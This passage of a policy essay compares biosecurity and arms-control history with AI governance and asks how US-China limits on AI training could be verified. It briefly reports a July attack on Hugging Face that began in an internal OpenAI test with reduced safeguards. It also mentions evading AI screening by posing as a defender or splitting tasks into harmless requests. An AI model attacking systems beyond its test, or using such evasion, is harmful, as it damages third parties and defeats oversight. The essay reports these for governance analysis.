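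The main limit on control through funding is that it works only on people who need the funder. An American university laboratory can hardly do without the NIH, but OpenAI and Anthropic can pay for training without a federal grant. The nearest equivalent for them is their investors, most of whom want them to go faster. Research grants could still carry safety conditions for academics, though academics don't build the largest models. The trouble over MERS mice is a warning for AI too, since a broad definition of dangerous research can stop work that would protect people.

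### Screening orders and customers

Control through suppliers is easier to apply to AI. Biologists can send a genetic sequence to a company and get the DNA by post. In 2002 American scientists built a working poliovirus from DNA they had ordered this way. Many large suppliers now compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. American rules issued in 2024 required researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. Trump sent those rules back for revision in May 2025, but his AI Action Plan that July also called for a screening requirement.

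Screening has gaps. Researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The team helped write an update that caught most, but not all, of the redesigned toxins.

AI companies do something similar when they restrict who can use a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first model with a "critical" level of hacking ability, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said releasing such a model required stronger safeguards.

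| | DNA by post | AI over the internet |
|---|---|---|
| What a supplier can check | The sequence and the customer | The request, the customer and how the model responds |
| How to deceive the supplier | Disguise the sequence, or split the order among companies | Pose as a defender, or split the task into harmless-looking requests |
| How to avoid the supplier | Buy a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory | Download a model whose weights are public |
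| Main sign of danger | Usually the sequence | Often only the customer's intentions |

An AI company can monitor what customers do for as long as they use its model and can cut off their access at any time, whereas a DNA supplier loses track of its product after shipping it. But requests to an AI model are harder to judge. Few people have a good reason to order smallpox genes, while a bank's security team and a thief may ask the same question about the same program. AI companies therefore have to rely more on knowing who their customers are. Both kinds of screening also fail if one careless supplier stays in business, and for AI that supplier can be anyone who publishes a capable model's weights.

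Screening customers doesn't prevent harm that a model causes by itself. The July attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test in which OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards, so there was no customer to check. The attack was more like the leak at Sverdlovsk than a forged DNA order, and the relevant precaution is containment inside the laboratory, which scientists chose at Asilomar in 1975. But *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* notes that the thinking that came out of that meeting equated containment with safety, which can't work for organisms that people intend to release, such as genetically modified crops. AI companies intend to release most of their models too. Containment can protect the public while a company trains and tests a model, but the company needs evidence that the model will behave safely outside containment before releasing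 it.

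## How can a policymaker test an analogy before acting on it?

The best-known procedures come from a Harvard course on the uses of history, which Ernest May taught with the political scientist Richard Neustadt. They published its main ideas as *Thinking in Time* in 1986. May had already argued that officials seize on the first analogy that comes to mind. He and Neustadt wanted procedures quick enough for people who have no time to read history before a meeting.

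### Neustadt and May's procedures

The policymaker first sorts the facts of the present problem into three columns: known, unclear and presumed. They then list the analogies people are using and note how each is similar to and different from the present problem. Finally, they test the presumptions, because the decision often depends on them.

One of the book's cases is the swine flu scare of 1976. In February a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of influenza. The virus resembled the one that scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which had killed more than half a million Americans. In March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population. The pandemic never came, and in December the government stopped the vaccinations because some of the more than 40 million people injected had developed a paralysing illness.

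Sorting the evidence into three columns, for what was known, unclear and presumed, would have shown how much of the plan was guesswork. Officials knew that one soldier had died, that about a dozen others had fallen ill, and that the virus could pass from person to person. It was unclear whether it would spread beyond the base. They presumed that a relative of the 1918 virus might kill on the same scale. A list of differences from 1918 would have included antibiotics, which can treat the pneumonia that killed many patients that year, and the fact that no world war was crowding soldiers into camps and ships.

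Neustadt and May suggest two ways to test a presumption. One is to ask experts for odds. In 1976 the government's advisers called a pandemic possible, and a president could hardly ignore that risk in an election year. Researchers later asked some of the experts how likely they had thought one was, and the answers ranged from about 2% to 20%.

The other test comes from Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the advisory committee, who asked what evidence would justify storing the vaccine instead of injecting it. His colleagues didn't pursue the question. If they had agreed in March that a Southern Hemisphere winter without outbreaks would be enough, the government would have had a reason to hold back by September. Neustadt and May turned his question into a general one: what new fact, by when, would change your mind?

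The procedures don't show which similarities matter, so two officials can fill in the same sheet and still disagree. A problem-specific comparison therefore also includes the mechanism behind the earlier outcome. Neustadt and May also knew how their cases ended, which made it easier to see what belonged in each column.

### Gavin on what historians can offer

In *Thinking Historically* (2025), the historian Francis Gavin argues that historians can help decision-makers mainly by improving their questions, since the past rarely supplies an answer. He warns that careless or dishonest users can mine the past "for any answer, any justification, any cause", a line quoted in *Francis J. Gavin's Thinking Historically and the Building Blocks of Strategy* (2026), an article for business strategists from The Strategy Leader's Craft.

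The article lists Gavin's twelve questions, several of which involve more than listing similarities. To answer "How did we get here?", an official has to trace a problem back to its causes, because people often start the story too recently. "What else is happening?" is about other events of the same period, and "How is this understood by others?" is about what a rival thinks the history means. "Was this inevitable?" helps the official avoid treating the actual outcome as the only possible one.

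Gavin also points out that people who cite an event often assume everyone agrees about what it meant. An American official who mentions the Baruch Plan may be thinking of a generous offer that Stalin refused, while a Chinese official may remember an attempt to keep the bomb in American hands.

Twelve open questions can leave an official with more doubts and no decision. Gavin replies that not acting also has consequences, so the official has to settle for the best available judgement. That is sensible, but it gives no rule for when to stop asking questions.

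### Structured analogies

The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong designed and tested a procedure for making forecasts from analogies. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007), they gave experts disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between countries over river water. Each description came with a short list of possible decisions, and the experts had to predict which one the parties had made.

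Some experts used only their judgement. Others listed every similar case they could think of, rated how similar each was to the conflict, and said which of the possible decisions it pointed to. An administrator then derived the forecast from these answers by a fixed rule, so experts couldn't ignore an inconvenient case.

| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 28% |
| Experts using unaided judgement | 32% |
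| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
| Experts with two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

Unaided experts barely beat chance, which may be the most striking result. The 60% figure needs more caution because Green and Armstrong didn't assign experience at random. Experts who had lived through a similar dispute may have predicted better for other reasons. In separate work on the same eight conflicts, Green found that students who acted out the parties' roles were right 62% of the time, so an official who can't find good precedents might learn more from a role-playing exercise.

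Structured analogies suit problems with many precedents, such as pay disputes with nurses, which thousands of employers have had and many experts have taken part in. They suit arms control between rivals less well, because very few people have negotiated it and the best-known cases mostly involve the same two governments, so those cases are hardly independent.

Suppose an expert wants to predict what kind of AI treaty the United States and China might sign. She rates the 1963 test ban 7 out of 10 for similarity and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles 6. The test ban left out the tests that would have required inspections on the other side's territory, while the missile treaty included such inspections. If she follows the closest case, she will predict a treaty without inspections. Lowering the first rating by one point and raising the second by one would reverse her prediction.

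### The RAND workshop

Policymakers can also use imagined futures when they have few precedents. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop that RAND and the Long Run Institute held in Washington in June 2024. The workshop combined history with backcasting, in which people imagine a future they would like and work backwards to the steps that could lead there.

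The 12 participants included business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress. One group received a scenario for 2045 in which AI lets billions of people vote directly on policy. The other received one in which people with and without AI implants live together happily. Each group imagined having written a best-selling book about how its scenario came about, and a journalist interviewed them about the book. Over lunch, historians presented three cases from the industrial era, on lost jobs, investment booms and monopolies. The groups then revised their stories.

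The participants mostly criticised the scenarios in the morning, then talked more broadly in the afternoon about institutions, regulation and the limits of central government. Lempert and colleagues think the history contributed to this change, but the design can't show that, because participants may have moved on to wider questions after lunch anyway. The organisers acknowledge that they did not formally evaluate what the cases added. They suggest surveying participants before and after, and comparing groups that receive history with groups that don't.

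The choice of cases may also have steered the discussion. The participants heard about monopolies at lunch, and monopoly was among their main worries by the end of the day. Gick and Holyoak's students similarly had fewer ideas of their own once they were given a story. The history did not settle disputes either. Some participants thought regulation had killed innovation on the railways, and others blamed the unions.

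### A live question: could the United States and China verify a limit on AI training?

In September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses the term "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

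On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the next round to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reports his speech, adds that in September Trump had been reluctant to accept new guardrails. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

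Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement after the meeting that the two had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement in less specific terms. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules for AI at the meeting, while Xi called for coordination on safety. Three days before the summit, the American government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

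By early December, neither government had announced a limit on training or a way to verify compliance with one, so Neustadt and May's columns might look like this.

| Known | Unclear | Presumed |
|---|---|---|
| The governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other of incidents | What counts as an incident | Each government would rather be warned than keep its own surprises |
| Large data centres are visible and use a lot of power | Whether records from chips can be trustworthy without revealing secrets | The most dangerous models need the most compute |
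| The United States is still restricting chip sales to China | Whether China would accept a limit while it is behind | A lead of some months won't become permanent |

The hotline is a closer precedent for the incident channel than a test ban is. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up this direct communications link in June 1963, and it needed no inspectors because neither side gave anything up. They signed the test ban about six weeks later, but the hotline agreement didn't make that easy, since the test ban had taken five years of negotiation.

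### Three inspections or seven

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins with a dispute over inspections in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Earthquake sensors couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. It asked for seven visits a year, and Khrushchev offered three. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt, or how much risk of spying, a government would accept, and neither came from a technical expert.

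A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the stakes. Suppose that sensors record 70 possible explosions a year, that some are secret tests and the rest are earthquakes, and that inspectors visit three of them at random. If there was one test, the chance of finding it is 3 in 70. If there were five, the chance of finding at least one is one minus the chance that all three visits go to earthquakes, which is 1 − (65/70 × 64/69 × 63/68), or about 20%.

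| Suspicious events a year | Secret tests among them | Chance of catching at least one with 3 visits | With 7 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1 | 4% | 10% |
| 70 | 5 | 20% | 42% |
| 20 | 1 | 15% | 35% |
| 20 | 5 | 60% | 92% |

With these numbers, better sensors help more than extra visits, because three visits among 20 suspicious events catch more cheating than seven among 70. Real inspectors would also choose the most suspicious events first, which would improve the odds. The quality of the seismology therefore mattered more than the difference between three and seven visits, which the politicians argued about.

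Gavin's question about how others understand events helps explain why neither side moved. Khrushchev believed American negotiators had told his officials that about three inspections would be enough. He said he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three, and he felt humiliated when Washington asked for more. American officials denied making such an offer, and Kennedy doubted the Senate would accept a treaty with too few inspections.

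In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. About two-thirds of all American nuclear tests took place after the treaty. A ban on every kind of test had to wait until 1996, when sensors were far better, and the US Senate rejected that treaty in 1999 despite the improved verification.

### From earthquakes to data centres

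The mechanism in 1963 was to ban the nuclear tests that governments could detect from outside each other's territory, and to drop the part of the ban that needed foreign inspectors. Verification explains where they drew the line between permitted and forbidden tests, but it doesn't explain everything about the treaty. Public fear of radioactive fallout and both leaders' fear after the Cuban missile crisis also contributed to it.

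For AI, Daley considers an agreement under which each country would declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of compute. Companies would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint body would compare these with lists of chips and ask for access when something looked wrong. The agreement would forbid secret runs but not cap declared ones, so both sides would give up less than under a limit on training. It resembles the 1963 treaty in one useful way, because that treaty also let weapons laboratories continue their work.

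| Condition behind the 1963 treaty | Does it hold for data centres? |
|---|---|
| Each side can detect a violation from outside | Partly. Satellites can see a large site but not what its chips are doing |
| The forbidden activity looks different from permitted activity | No. Training a model and serving customers can both keep a building full of chips busy |
| Checking doesn't require access to the other side's secrets | Doubtful. Detailed records might reveal how a company trains its models |
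| Each side can continue its most valued work | Yes under a duty to declare; no under a strict cap |
| Both sides gain from the agreement | Unknown. It depends on whether a lead in AI lasts |

The second condition causes the most trouble. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A training run of that size would therefore take about 29,000 chips working for 100 days and use roughly 40 megawatts of power. Many ordinary data centres use that much, so an inspector might not be able to tell a forbidden training run from harmless computing, just as a nuclear test in 1963 might have been mistaken for an earthquake.

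Chip records could shorten the list of suspicious sites, as better sensors shortened the list of suspicious earthquakes. Daley also describes chips that could prove cryptographically how they had been used, without disclosing the training process. But neither government has tested such a system on the other's data centres. Daley's first warning, which draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, is that access good enough to reassure one side may also show it where the other is vulnerable. AI makes this worse, because a model that is better at spotting a hidden training run in the records may also be better at working out trade secrets from them.

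A fixed threshold would also weaken over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, after two years a training run just below the threshold could match one that had originally needed eight times as much compute. The negotiators would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would bring more data centres under suspicion.

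On this evidence, the two governments could probably verify a duty to declare the largest runs if both opened their data centres to some monitoring, but not from outside alone. A strict cap on capability would be even harder to verify, since compute measures capability only roughly. An agreement modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would face the same obstacles.

Alexander's question then applies to both supporters and opponents of a limit. A supporter should be ready to drop the limit if small, undeclared sites produce models as dangerous as the largest ones. An opponent should reconsider if inspectors reliably find secret runs in a realistic trial. One precedent for such a trial is from 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. This helped both governments ratify a limit they had signed in 1974. The United States and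 China could begin their own trials with a harmless training run in each country.

### Technical questions that decide which case applies

Whether either government would want such an agreement depends on facts about AI that nobody knows yet. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, aims to identify the most important of these. It draws on interviews with senior figures in security, science and economics, including a former secretary of the navy, a former national security adviser and officials at American weapons laboratories. None of the interviewees claimed to be able to predict how AI would affect international security.

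One of the paper's main questions is whether AI improves gradually or abruptly as developers add compute. Pruet and colleagues imagine two countries, one permanently behind the other. If the benefits arrive gradually, the trailing country would lose more by attacking than by waiting, but it has a stronger reason to attack first if a small lead can suddenly become decisive. They also describe an intermediate case, "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few areas, such as cyberattacks, and ordinary elsewhere.

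This also determines whether Daley's bargain is possible. He thinks mutual warning is attractive when neither side expects a lead to last. If a lead could last, the country in front would gain from secrecy and have little reason to accept monitoring. The paper doesn't match its questions to historical cases, but different answers would favour different cases.

| Technical uncertainty | One answer | The opposite answer |
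|---|---|---|
| How does capability grow with compute? | Gradually: closer to electricity, where a short lead mattered little | Abruptly: closer to 1945–49, when one country had the atomic bomb |
| How much compute does a dangerous capability need? | A great deal: closer to the test ban, with a few large sites to watch | Little: closer to encryption, which anyone with a computer could use |
| Can a small data centre make major discoveries unseen? | No: outside monitoring gives useful warning | Yes: closer to the secret Soviet biological weapons programme |

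Pruet and colleagues take the last possibility seriously. They write that advances made in a small data centre may be "essentially impossible" for an adversary to see from outside. They also propose measuring how much AI output a country can produce and how quickly it could redirect its computers in a national emergency. These measurements would help an official choose between historical cases more than another list of similarities would.

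An obvious limitation of the paper is that OpenAI sells the technology in question and chose whom to interview. The people thanked in the paper include OpenAI's chief economist. An outside group might have asked more about the companies' conduct. The paper also suggests that the early Cold War may be the closest historical analogue, but that comparison is too broad to answer any of the paper's questions.

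### Do the procedures improve real decisions?

The best evidence concerns forecasts. Besides Green and Armstrong's experiments, a 2015 study by Nikolopoulos and colleagues, *Relative Performance of Methods for Forecasting Special Events*, found that structured analogies improved accuracy by 8.4% over unaided judgement, while groups that discussed the problem improved it by 54.4%. An official with limited time might therefore do better to discuss the problem with a group than to work through structured analogies alone, though the two can be combined.

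Results from forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies also suggest that it helps to check how often similar events have happened before. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved forecasts by 6 to 11%. The training taught this check among other things, and the researchers couldn't isolate how much of the gain came from it.

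Procedures that seem sensible don't always reduce bias. Intelligence analysts use a method called analysis of competing hypotheses, in which they compare each piece of evidence with several explanations to avoid favouring the one they started with. Dhami and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 50 analysts to use it or not. Those who used it skipped some of the steps, and the method had mixed effects on bias and may have made their judgements less consistent. A busy minister's staff could easily skip steps too when listing the likenesses and differences in an analogy.

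The surgeon Atul Gawande's book *The Checklist Manifesto* inspired Gavin's list of questions. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals, deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% once staff began using a safety checklist, but a later study of 101 hospitals in Ontario found no significant improvement. Surgeons also perform the same operations many times and soon learn whether the patient lived, whereas a government may decide only once whether to sign an AI treaty and may never find out what would have happened otherwise.

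Neustadt and May hoped for only small improvements, and nobody has shown in a controlled trial that officials who use their procedures, or Gavin's, make better decisions. A crisis exercise could serve as such a trial. Organisers could give every team the same facts about a Chinese or American AI incident, ask a randomly chosen half to complete the three columns and answer Alexander's question, and have outside judges score the plans without knowing which team wrote them. They could also record whether teams changed their minds after learning the fact they had said would change them.
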